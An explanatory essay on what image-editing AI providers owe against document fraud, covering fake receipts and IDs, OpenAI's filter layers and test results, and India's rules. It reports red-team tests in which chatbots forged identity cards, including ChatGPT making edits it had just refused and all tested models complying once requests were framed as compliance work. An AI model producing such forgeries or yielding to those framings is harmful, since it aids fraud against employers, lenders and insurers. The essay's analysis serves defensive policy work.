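# What duties image-editing AI providers owe against document fraud

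## How an edited image becomes a forged document, and who could stop it

Document fraud is the use of a forged or altered document, or an image of one, to obtain something by deception. A tenant raises the salary on a payslip to get a lease, or a policyholder adds a few hundred pounds to a repair invoice before sending it to the insurer. Neither trick is new. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) recalls in *Faking Receipts with AI* that forging a receipt once took special paper and printers and later, when receipts became computerised, some artistic skill. AI models that edit a picture from a typed instruction have made both unnecessary for many forgeries. Companies sell access to these models to a very large public, most of whom use them harmlessly. Lawmakers, courts and the companies are still working out what duties the companies have when a customer uses a model to forge a document.

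In a simple case, an employee on a work trip pays $48 for dinner and photographs the receipt. She uploads the photo to an image editor and asks it to change the total to $84 and adjust the items and tax to match. Within a minute she has an altered photo, which she attaches to her expense claim. Her employer's software reads the total and, because it is below the amount that requires a manager's review, pays her $36 more than she spent.

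The provider is the company that developed the model. It offers the model through its own app or through an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests, often in bulk. The employee is the user, and she may never have dealt with the provider. She may have used a photo-retouching app made by an API customer, a business that builds on the provider's model and may serve users of its own. The relying party is the person or organisation that accepts a document as proof, in this case her employer and in others a lender, an insurer or a landlord.

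Each party's ability to stop the fraud depends on what it can see. The provider receives the photo and the instruction and produces the result, but if the request came through the retouching app, the provider's account holder is the app's maker. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has added a safety identifier to individual API requests so that it can trace abuse. The app's maker may hold the employee's email address and card details. The employer sees only the finished picture, but it may also hold the one record that contradicts it, a company card statement showing $48. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, recommends matching receipts to card data as the defence.

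Only the employee knows what the picture is for. A film crew that needs a prop receipt could type the same instruction. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and their use in deception, makes this point about documents generally: the same image can be a draft or template in ordinary creative use and a payment record once somebody claims it is one. The deception happens after the provider has produced the image, so any action the provider takes must rest on a guess about purpose.

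### Editing a receipt and inventing one

A model that generates a receipt from nothing has to invent the restaurant's layout and typeface, the prices, the tax number, the paper and the light on the table, and any of these can be wrong. A model that edits a receipt starts from a picture of a real one and an instruction. Some tools also take a mask, which marks the region to change. Others redraw the whole picture, using the upload as a guide, and try to reproduce everything the instruction left alone. Either way, the genuine layout, the crease in the paper and the shadow of the phone survive, and only a small field changes. An employer who calls the restaurant will learn that it exists and that somebody did eat there that evening.

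A forger can also fix flaws in an edited image, for example by asking for a correction when the new digits sit a little too high and keeping the rest. Wu and colleagues want security testers to try whole sequences of edits, because a filter's response to one blunt request is weak evidence of how it will respond to a series of small revisions. They add that cheap, fast versions of the models make this trial and error more affordable.

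Image generators were of little use for forging documents until they could render text. Earlier models drew convincing faces and landscapes but garbled lettering, and a receipt is almost entirely text. Its figures must also be consistent, with the items adding up to the subtotal and the tax following from it. Developers then improved text rendering for legitimate uses such as posters, packaging and translation. Wu and colleagues observe that the same ability is what someone needs to counterfeit an invoice, receipt or notice, though accuracy still varies with the script, type size and layout. A dense bank statement is presumably harder to get right than a restaurant receipt.

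Fraud-checking firms link the change to particular model releases. SAP Concur, AppZen and Rydoo, which all sell expense software, traced the 2025 wave of fake receipts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to International Business Times UK in *AI Tools Fuel Rise in Fake Business Receipts as Companies Lose Millions*. Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity for Experian in Australia and New Zealand, told Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*, of a "really tight correlation" between the arrival of Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025 and better fake payslips and bank statements. Experian also sells fraud services, and a correlation in time does not show which tool made which file, but the timing fits the models' new abilities. Some users now ask for the look of a photograph as well as convincing text. With the right prompt, a model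 can add thermal-paper texture, creases and phone-camera blur, as the accountants' body ICAEW describes in *Expenses fraud*.

### Identity documents, financial records and everyday proofs

The receipt is the mildest case, and providers' duties may reasonably depend on the document. Identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, are issued by a state, follow a published design and help people get other things, especially a bank account. The Chinese news outlets Jiemian News and ThePaper reported in April 2026 that conversational edits could replace portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents, and journalists have run similar tests on ChatGPT. A provider has a fair chance of recognising an uploaded passport, and few people have an honest reason to change the name on one.

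Financial records include payslips, bank statements and tax forms. Thousands of employers and banks issue them in thousands of different layouts, and a lender may lend a large sum based on a few pages. Atkinson said Experian sees the greatest exposure in mortgages and vehicle finance.

Everyday proofs are the receipts, repair invoices and photos of damage that small payments depend on. They have no standard form. The German insurers' association GDV writes in *When images lie* that such evidence lets insurers pay honest customers quickly. That speed depends on not examining each item closely. These proofs are the hardest for a provider to police, because a photo of a receipt looks like many other photos that people want straightened, brightened or translated.

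### Four duties a provider might carry

The duty to enforce usage rules requires a provider to act on its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. This means running safety classifiers (models that check requests, uploaded images or outputs and block those that break the policy), refusing prohibited requests, and closing accounts. In the dinner example, the editor would refuse to change the total.

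Under a marking duty, the provider allows the edit but marks the output so that software can identify it as AI-made. It can hide a watermark in the pixels, which a matching detector can read, or attach Content Credentials, signed metadata that records which tool made or edited the file. The employer's software could then detect the mark if it checks for it and the mark is still there. Schneier notes that taking a photo or screenshot of the picture removes the metadata.

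Customer verification, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, requires the provider to check who a customer is before giving access. It would not have blocked the employee, though it might have deterred her. It would also give an investigator a name, but if she used an app that reaches the provider through an API, that name would probably be the app maker's.

The last duty is to pay for harm. The employer that lost $36 would recover it from the provider, perhaps under product liability, the law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. One obstacle is that the employer's loss is a pure economic loss, meaning that it did not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Many legal systems are reluctant to compensate such losses outside a contract.

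An image-editing provider may take the same precaution because of a legal duty, a voluntary commitment or a contract. A legal duty comes from a statute or a court, and a regulator or a victim can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company chose to make and can usually withdraw. A contract binds only its parties, so a provider can cut off an API customer who breaks its usage policy, but an employer deceived by a forged document is not a party and normally has no claim under the contract. All three can apply to marking images. In the European Union, the transparency obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act have bound companies since 2 August 2026, while adherence to the code of practice on marking and labelling remains voluntary. A provider could also require customers, in its API terms, to leave the marks in place.

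A duty is worth imposing only if it stops forgeries or exposes them before the relying party pays. Counting refused prompts doesn't measure this, because a refused user may succeed on the next attempt. The duty's benefits must also be weighed against the burden on honest users. A filter strict enough to catch an altered dinner bill will also turn away a film crew that needs a prop receipt, and an identity check puts every customer's passport in one more database. The line between fraud and honest use is not always clear, either. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* acknowledges that an employee is sometimes only trying to recreate a lost receipt.

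A forger refused by one provider can still use Photoshop, websites that fill in receipt templates, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control. One such model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, can edit a masked part of an image. For an organised gang, a refusal by one large provider is an inconvenience. It may be enough to stop an employee padding a dinner expense, who turned to the chatbot because it took no skill or trouble. How much a duty achieves when forgers can get around it therefore depends on who is forging and for how much money.

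### How much fraud there is

Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot be used to measure how common misuse of current image models is. The available figures count different things, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem.

The main official count comes from the FBI, which has no product to sell. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes a section on artificial intelligence for the first time. The report records 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its $20.9 billion in losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and in these the AI typically supplied conversation, cloned voices or videos of celebrities. Identity theft, the category closest to forged documents, accounted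 for 460 complaints and $1.6 million.

The FBI has no category for forged documents, and it tags any complaint that mentions AI as "AI related". The tag covers some cases in which AI played little part. It also misses many in which the victim never suspected AI, a problem the FBI notes with investment scams. An employer who reimbursed an inflated dinner receipt is unlikely to report it to the FBI. The $893 million figure is fair evidence that AI has become a routine part of online fraud, but it is almost useless for judging how much fraud involves edited documents.

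AppZen, which sells software that audits expense claims and detects fakes, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September 2025 they made up about 14%, according to Fox Business's *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, and by mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8%. The last figure represents 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming a modest total of $148,143. The average was about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates, PYMNTS reported. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and the largest total for a single person was $12,900, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

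The jump from nothing to 70.8% is a change in share, so it could have happened without any rise in cheating if employees who used to fill in templates had switched tools. It also depends on what AppZen's software could recognise at each date. AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma told Treasury News Network that all kinds of fake receipts together are still an "extremely small percentage" of those employees submit. The data show that the forgers are mostly ordinary staff claiming small sums that fall below approval limits, which matters for the duties, but they do not separate edited receipts from invented ones.

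Insurers report larger totals but give less detail about AI. In 2025 Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, according to Recamara's *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 suspected cases and prevented almost £174 million in losses, up 10.5% on the year, according to Recamara (2026), *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*. Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million in fraudulent claims, up 71%. These figures are fairly solid as counts of suspected fraud because they come from the companies' own investigators, but they cover fraud of every kind, including staged crashes. Aviva's total was the first to include the Direct Line brands it had bought, and Admiral credits part of its rise to better detection. Admiral's claims handlers report increasing use of AI to exaggerate claims, and mention a designer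 watch digitally altered to look damaged, but they say many of the manipulated images they see are amateurish.

Surveys produce much bigger numbers because they ask people what they would do or have done. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reported that 36% of American consumers would consider digitally altering a claim photo or document to strengthen their case. The share was 55% among Generation Z and 12% among baby boomers, according to Carrier Management (2026). Verisk, which sells image forensics to insurers, surveyed 1,000 consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026. People who would consider an edit may never file a false claim, and some may have been thinking only of brightening a dark photograph. Verisk also reported that 98% of insurers believe AI editing tools are driving a rise in digital fraud,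 which is an opinion too, though insurers are well placed to judge.

In a survey published in June 2026, Emburse, which sells expense-management software, asked about past conduct. Four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt: 19% for a purchase that never happened, 15% to inflate a real expense and 6% to replace a lost receipt. (The three figures add up to 40, so they are probably shares of all the US employees asked.) The 15% are in the position of the employee with the $48 dinner, and Emburse's question is one of the few that separates them from people who invent a purchase. The 40% is hard to reconcile with Verma's "extremely small percentage", but the two figures count different things. Emburse's figure includes anyone who has ever used AI to inflate a single lunch, while AppZen's 1,471 receipts include that person's only if the employer was a client and the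 software caught it.

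## ChatGPT Images and the rule against fraud

An employee who wants to pad a dinner receipt will probably try the chatbot already on her phone, which for many people is ChatGPT. OpenAI, its developer, reported that its image models were producing more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and 4 billion a week by November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). OpenAI has a rule against fraud, enforces it with a chain of filters, and publishes test results for those filters. Journalists and a detection company have still often succeeded in getting forged documents out of ChatGPT.

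OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their present form since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid illicit activities, attempts to bypass safeguards, and the use of a person's photorealistic likeness without consent where it could confuse people about what is authentic. The likeness rule would cover putting a stranger's face on a driving licence. The policies do not mention passports, payslips or receipts.

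The rule therefore concerns the user's purpose, which a provider can only guess at when a request arrives. This is reasonable in a contract but makes the rule hard for a filter to apply.

A customer who breaks the rule may lose access, but can appeal if OpenAI has made a mistake. Only OpenAI can enforce the rule. It can also rewrite it, and its changelog lists 14 revisions since February 2021. In India, by contrast, the law now imposes a duty to block false documents.

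### Four places to stop a forgery

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document that OpenAI published with the model on 8 September, describes the company's filters in the order they apply to a request. Suppose the employee uploads the photo of her $48 receipt and asks for a total of $84.

Before her request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it appears to break them. The request is easy to catch if she says she wants to overcharge her employer. But few people would say that, and a bare instruction to change one number to another is unremarkable.

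A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and images she has supplied together. OpenAI's September card, unlike the April one, lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. Detecting document fraud requires this kind of check, because a photo of a receipt and a request to change a number are each harmless alone, and only the combination suggests an altered receipt.

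The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the strongest check for many kinds of prohibited content, such as sexual or gory images, because the violation is visible in the picture. A well-edited receipt looks genuine, so the monitor has very little evidence of fraud unless it also checks the original photo and the instruction. It is better suited to passports and licences, where OpenAI could choose to block any realistic output.

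The fourth safeguard is account suspension. OpenAI's usage policies allow it to withdraw access for any breach, but the September card mentions suspension only in connection with biological weapons risks. Reasoning models and human reviewers check conversations for those risks afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. The company also refers to "broader offline and online monitoring and enforcement" without saying whether anyone looks for customers who forge documents.

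### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released on 21 April, gives the clearest account of how much each layer contributes. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to draw out prohibited images, let the model produce the pictures, and had an automated grader judge each one ten times. The grader found that 685 images violated policy. OpenAI then measured which of the 685 its filters would have caught.

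The image filter caught 598 of the 685 prohibited images, or 87.3%. The prompt filter caught 529, or 77.2%, but only 60 of those had got past the image filter. Together the two stopped 658 and missed 27. OpenAI correctly reports that 99.1% of adversarial prompts ended safely, but 3.9% of the prohibited images would have reached the user.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request and can use tools before it generates an image. This mode produced prohibited images far less often (464 in 6,944 attempts) because OpenAI has trained it to respond to bad requests with harmless images. The filters caught a smaller share of the prohibited images in this mode, 87.5%, and the prompt filter alone caught fewer than half. The overall share of safe outcomes was almost the same in both modes, at 99.2% for thinking mode.

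The September card breaks its results down by type of harm for Sunburst and Flare, the two models that make up Images 2.5. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends Sunburst when precise editing matters and Flare for quick everyday images, so a careful forger is more likely to choose Sunburst. Across all categories, 1.09% of Sunburst's adversarial prompts and 1.41% of Flare's ended with a prohibited image that the filters did not block, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. In the category "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", the new models did slightly worse than Images 2.0, with rates of 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45%. Both new models had their highest rates in this category.

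OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unblocked images is statistically significant. All nine percentages in the wrongdoing rows fit a set of 245 prompts, which would mean that a prohibited image got past the filters on 7 prompts with Sunburst, 8 with Flare and 6 with Images 2.0. Seven in 245 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%, so the figures don't prove that the safeguards got worse.

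Sunburst's filters also seem to have been less effective against wrongdoing than against the other categories, because wrongdoing is harder to see in a picture. If every blocked request would otherwise have led to a prohibited image, the filters stopped 25 of 32 in the wrongdoing category, or about 78%, compared with more than 99% for sexual images.

These numbers don't show how well the filters stop document fraud, because forgery has no category of its own. A fake payslip would presumably count as nonviolent wrongdoing, but the same row also covers violent crime, and OpenAI does not say how many of its prompts, if any, concerned documents. The grader may also have labeled a forged invoice safe because it looked ordinary, which would have improved the score. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to one fixed set of prompts, which do not reflect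 normal traffic. The published results also include no test of honest requests, so they don't show how often the filters turn away a translator or a designer.

The figures above describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Images 2.6, launched on 4 November, has faster output and more precise control over rounds of editing. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, covering safety evaluations and safeguards.

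### More than a hundred fakes

About a week after the April card came out, a writer for The Atlantic used Images 2.0 to make fake documents. The resulting article, *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), reports that the writer made more than 100 fraudulent images "with little effort". They included prescriptions for opioids, doctor's notes, vaccination cards, tax forms, invoices, passports, a Chase cheque and a Washington, D.C. driving licence made by editing the city's own published sample.

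Some of the results had flaws. A pharmacy receipt had the right subtotal but the wrong state tax, a forged boarding pass would probably not have scanned, and the handwriting on the prescriptions looked as if it had been done with a stylus on a tablet. Fake screenshots, such as bank alerts and ride receipts, came out best. The writer thought the licence might fool a hotel receptionist who accepts a photo of an ID, but not airport security.

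OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wants to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies, and pointed to its several layers of protection and the metadata in its images. Google, whose tools also produced fakes for the writer, said its tools "continually get better" at enforcing their limits. Chase asked the whole industry, including AI companies, to work to stop such crimes at the source.

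Persistence could explain how one journalist collected a hundred forgeries in a matter of days when 99.1% of adversarial prompts end safely. A patient user can collect a hundred successes from a filter that works most of the time, and The Atlantic did not count refusals, so its test gives no failure rate. I doubt that persistence is the main explanation, though.

OpenAI's test prompts covered every kind of harm, while the writer asked only for documents. The spokesperson's reply suggests that the company deliberately allows a wide range of document images. If so, many of the writer's fakes would have counted as safe in OpenAI's test.

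### The same identity card in four chatbots

Abrar's *We tested four AI models on fake IDs* describes a more controlled comparison than the Atlantic writer's improvised attempts. Researchers at Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that studies disinformation, took a sample of the Bangladeshi national identity card from the internet, a stock photo and an invented man's identity. They gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude the same core requests to change the photo, then the names, the card number and the signature. They then repeated the test with a Malaysian card for the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and an Arizona card for Donald Trump.

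| System | Bangladeshi card, invented man | Malaysian and Arizona cards, politicians |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Changed the photo and number; refused the names, then changed some personal details along with the number; refused the signature | Changed the photo; refused to change personal details |
| Claude | Pasted a new photo and names over the old ones, with repeated warnings; refused the signature | Refused |
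| Gemini | Changed everything, with no warning | Changed the photo and details on both |
| Grok | Changed the photo, names and number, with no warning and some distortion | Produced both after repeated requests, with errors |

ChatGPT's result is the most instructive for filter designers. ChatGPT refused to change the names, but when the researchers then asked for a new card number, it made that change and some of the changes it had just refused. A check that considers each message separately can miss this, because the forbidden instruction is still in the conversation when the next, milder one arrives. Wu and colleagues' advice to test whole sequences of edits applies here.

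Grok, like ChatGPT and Claude, recognized the document as a national identity card although the researchers never called it one, and Grok edited it anyway. Claude's results varied by country. It refused outright for the two politicians and made crude, heavily caveated edits to the Bangladeshi card, but the test can't separate the effect of the country from that of the famous face. The sample was also small, with four chatbots and a handful of conversations, and Dismislab did not try the cards on any verification system.

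In these tests, the wording of a company's policy predicted little about how its model would behave. Abrar found that all four companies prohibit fraudulent use. Google's policy bars fraud, scams and impersonation. xAI's terms explicitly mention forgery, which OpenAI's do not, yet Grok edited the cards without objection. Dismislab found no public statement from Google or xAI that their models would always refuse to make a government identity document. When the researchers asked Gemini about this afterwards, it replied that it would "strictly refuse" and described a layered system for detecting such requests. The test had shown no sign of that system, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence about them.

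### Sixty-nine out of seventy-five

The most quoted figure on the subject comes from AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images. In a press release of 2 June, *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), the company reports that it obtained a synthetic passport, driving licence or national identity card in 69 of 75 attempts, using 16 image models from 14 vendors. All the prompts came from posts that had circulated on the social network X since 29 April. A provider that had followed those posts would have had a month to adjust its filters.

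The 92% figure reflects how often the models complied more than how realistic their documents were. AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) graded each result as high-fidelity, low-fidelity or declined, and the 69 documents include some with wrong fonts, garbled fine print and seals of the wrong size. Only five models produced documents without noticeable defects: ChatGPT Images 2.0, Grok, Recraft v4 (from a design-software company) and two of Google's, Nano Banana and Imagen 4 Ultra. Some press coverage missed this distinction. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reported that most of the models could generate realistic documents, but the audit found that only five of the 16 could.

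AI or Not has an obvious interest in alarming banks, and the same article advertises that its own detector caught every fake. But it disclosed its method and its limits, and it told the vendors two weeks before publication. It judged the images by eye and ran none of them through the checks a bank might use, such as verifying the check digits in a passport's machine-readable lines or querying the issuer's database. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) examined forensic authenticity using several publicly available model families, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano Banana. It found that the models could copy the look of an identity document but not its forensic authenticity. The paper dates from January, before Images 2.0, and its finding is of little help to a landlord who only glances at a photo.

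All 16 models in the audit, including those that had refused the plain request, produced identity documents when the testers presented the request as professional work, such as a compliance review. This matters for any filter that tries to judge purpose, because a user can easily give a reason that the provider cannot check.

### Weaker filters in the API?

AI or Not reports that ChatGPT and Recraft v4 declined to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps, but that both produced them through the API. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, concluded that the protections were "sitting in the wrong place". If he is right, this matters a good deal for fraud, because an organised forger would prefer an API, which can produce documents in bulk.

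The headline overstates the evidence for the gap. The AI or Not testers reached OpenAI's model through Fal, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, so their results may depend on how Fal configured the requests. OpenAI's API lets developers choose between default image filtering and a less restrictive "low" setting, and it is unclear which applied in the tests. When OpenAI opened its first GPT image model to developers in 2025, it wrote that the API had the same safety guardrails as ChatGPT, and mentioned the adjustable setting in the same passage.

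Some developers have the opposite complaint. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one reports that the API refused image requests, even on the low setting, that always succeeded in ChatGPT. One user's post proves little about how often this happens, but it is consistent with the app and the API filtering differently, with the API sometimes stricter. There is also reason to expect a difference because in ChatGPT a conversational model reads the request first and may decline to pass it on, whereas a developer can send a prompt straight to the image model and has only the filters to get past.

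Since November, companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models must first get its review and approval, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). This appears to include platforms like Fal. The requirement does not apply to businesses that only build the models into an app's features, so the maker of the photo-retouching app in the dinner example would not need approval, though it might have to verify its organisation's identity before using the image models.

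### Honest requests that look like forgeries

If a provider introduced stricter filters, it would turn away other honest customers besides the film crew. A software designer needs a realistic bank alert for an app mock-up. A visa applicant wants a foreign invoice translated with its layout intact. A café owner who printed the wrong date on a receipt wants to correct it before sending it to a customer. Each of these users uploads or describes a document and asks for a convincing version with different text.

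The number of honest requests a stricter filter blocks for each forgery it stops depends mostly on the share of requests that are dishonest. No provider has published that share, so this example uses assumed rates. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week is an edit to a receipt or invoice, that makes 4 million edits, and if 1% of those are forgeries that now get through, that makes 40,000 forgeries. A new filter that stops 80% of the forgeries and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest edits would stop 32,000 forgeries and block 198,000 honest requests a week, about six for every forgery stopped.

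In general, the number of honest requests blocked per forgery stopped is

(share of honest requests blocked × share of requests that are honest) ÷ (share of forgeries caught × share of requests that are forgeries).

With the filter still catching 80% of forgeries, the result changes enormously with the mix of requests:

| Forgeries among the requests | Honest requests blocked per forgery stopped, if the filter blocks 5% of honest ones | The same, if it blocks 1% |
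|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62 | 12 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The bottom row might describe requests to change the name on a photographed passport. In that row, the filter blocks one honest user for every 16 forgeries, so a provider has little excuse for not using it. Receipts probably belong in one of the top two rows.

Even for receipts, refusing some honest requests to stop forgeries may be worthwhile. The AI-generated fakes in AppZen's data averaged about $100 each. If the filter refuses six honest requests for each forgery it stops, it saves more than it costs as long as each refusal costs an honest user less than about $16 in time and trouble. That assumes every stopped forgery would have been paid and no refused forger succeeds elsewhere. If half of the refused forgers succeed elsewhere, the break-even falls to $8. If only 0.1% of requests are forgeries,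 it falls to about $1.60 even when both assumptions hold.

A provider can also improve the odds by blocking only new amounts, names or dates on photos of genuine documents. This filter would spare users who translate an invoice or straighten or brighten a photo, since those edits leave the figures alone. It would also spare the film crew, which can use a receipt from an invented restaurant. It would still block the café owner, who could reprint the receipt from the till instead. The forger could invent a receipt too, but would lose the advantages of editing a real one. Thinking mode tends to turn bad requests into harmless pictures, so a provider might also supply the document with a visible "sample" stamp across it, which the designer could accept but the forger couldn't use.

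### Accounts closed for forgery

Filters check one request or one conversation, but an account's history can reveal a pattern. The Atlantic's writer made more than 100 fake documents and mentions no warning or suspension, and neither company's reply, as reported in the article, refers to closing accounts. Account monitoring ought to detect someone making that many fakes, even if each image could pass for a prop. The writer had a good reason, but OpenAI's current policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which could apply to anyone who repeats the exercise. OpenAI may want the clause to stop attackers from posing as researchers, but it puts the people best able to check the company's figures at risk of losing their accounts.

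OpenAI publishes only selected cases about the accounts it closes. Its February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes romance scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging and fluent messages. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that one group ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and impersonated real attorneys and US law enforcement to target people who had already lost money to fraud.

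The one clear forgery comes from the fake lawyers, who used an older OpenAI image model to make a bar-association membership card, according to The Atlantic. The card was part of a larger deception carried out mostly through text, and nothing in the case shows whether the image filters had a chance to stop it. Neither of the two system cards gives the number of accounts suspended for forging documents, so outsiders cannot estimate it, even roughly.

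OpenAI's policies commit the company to reporting any child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. They contain no similar commitment for forged documents, so they do not commit OpenAI to telling a bank that a customer has been imitating its cheques.

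## Banknotes in Photoshop and false documents in India

OpenAI's filters have to classify a request as forgery or not from a picture and an instruction. For banknotes, central banks removed most of that guesswork more than twenty years ago by hiding a signal in the notes and giving makers of software and copiers a detector for it, which the companies adopted voluntarily. Since February 2026, India's rules have required services that create or edit realistic synthetic images to stop users from making false documents, but the government supplies no detector.

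### How Photoshop recognises a banknote

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on the threat from colour copiers and scanners, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* describes a working party seeking acceptance from hardware and software companies for a technology to "interfere with the unauthorised reproduction of banknotes". The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now runs the scheme, has 36 members, including the European Central Bank.

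Their Counterfeit Deterrence System relies on a digital watermark from the company Digimarc. The issuing bank builds the watermark into the artwork of the note, so a good scan of a genuine note carries it too. When somebody tries to reproduce the scan, software with the detector finds the watermark and stops. A dialog box tells the user that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs, and directs them to rulesforuse.org, the CBCDG's website. In Photoshop, the file does not open at all. The detector doesn't need to guess what the user intends or recognise a banknote by its appearance, because the issuer has marked the genuine article in advance. (SynthID and similar watermarks work in reverse, since the provider marks the AI-made picture.)

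Adobe built the detector into Photoshop CS in October 2003, its spokesman Russell Brady told GCN (2004), a trade publication on government technology. He said Adobe was not the first to use the technology, which was also in other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers. The Federal Reserve had asked the industry for help, and no general law required the companies to agree. The central banks provided the code free of charge, reportedly without explaining how it worked.

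Agreeing was a small burden for Adobe because it did not have to design a detector and few of its customers need to edit a sharp scan of a banknote. The central banks asked Adobe not to publicise the feature, and the Federal Reserve cited confidentiality agreements when it declined to say how many companies had adopted the code. Some customers presumably learned of the feature when a file would not open.

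### Twenty years without a published result

CBCDG's *CDS*, a public question-and-answer page, gives no estimate of how many counterfeits the system has prevented. According to the page, overall levels of counterfeit currency remain low, and the system is one layer of protection alongside visible security features and the public's own checks. A working detector could explain the low levels, but so could holograms and careful shopkeepers. Secrecy about which products contain the detector makes a better test difficult, because outsiders can't compare counterfeits made with and without it.

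The best indirect evidence is that the central banks keep paying for the system. They extended Digimarc's contract two years early, to the end of 2029. The banks see the counterfeits that police and shops hand in, so their opinion deserves some weight, though they also have a reason to defend a scheme they created.

A counterfeiter can avoid the detector by using an old version of Photoshop or a program whose maker never adopted it. But a counterfeit note has to exist on paper, so central banks have another chance to stop it at the copier. A forged passport uploaded to open a bank account may never be printed, so a check in the editing software may have no such backup.

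Artists and graphic designers complained that the system would make it harder to use pictures of money lawfully. CBCDG's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* acknowledges that some countries forbid any reproduction of banknotes, even for art or advertising, while others allow limited use under specific rules. A detector that blocks every protected note therefore obstructs designers making lawful advertisements as well as counterfeiters. In response to suspicions about privacy, the CBCDG says that the system does not track anyone's use of a computer and that independent testing confirmed this.

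### India's duty to prevent false documents

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its IT Rules, which govern online intermediaries, on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (Freshfields, 2026) explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to those records. The amendments concern "synthetically generated information" (SGI). According to the legal news service SCC Online (2026), SGI is audio or visual material that is created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that depicts a person or event in a way likely to be mistaken for a real one.

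A service whose tools can create or alter SGI must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to stop users from making unlawful material. The rules list SGI that creates or alters a "false document or false electronic record" alongside child sexual abuse material, material about obtaining weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, in its *Summary Note* (2026), stresses that services must prevent such material, not just respond to takedown requests. Prevention is the important part for document fraud because a forger sends the picture privately to a lender or an employer, who does not know that there is anything to report.

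The exception for documents covers their "routine or good-faith" creation, formatting and design, including drafts, templates and hypothetical examples, as long as no false document results. Other exceptions cover edits that do not change the meaning, such as colour correction, and translation that does not alter any material part. These exceptions seem to protect some of the honest users a strict filter might turn away, including the visa applicant who wants an invoice translated and the designer mocking up a bank alert. The café owner correcting the date on a receipt is in a weaker position, because the date is a material part of it.

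How the IT Rules apply to false documents depends largely on what makes a document "false". India's penal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, uses the same phrase in its forgery provisions, where a document is false only if its maker acts dishonestly or fraudulently. The IT Rules refer to that code elsewhere, and MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added two references that the February notification had left out. If the phrase means the same in the Rules, an identical receipt is lawful as a film prop but unlawful in an expense claim. A provider in India would then have to guess the user's purpose, as OpenAI does under its own rule against fraud.

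### What a provider risks

A provider that neglects the duty may lose its safe harbour under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which protects it from liability for what other people do on its service. According to Freshfields, companies that breached the earlier version of the rules also faced fines and possible criminal liability. The service must warn users every three months that it can suspend their accounts and that, where the law requires it, it will disclose an offender's identity to the victim.

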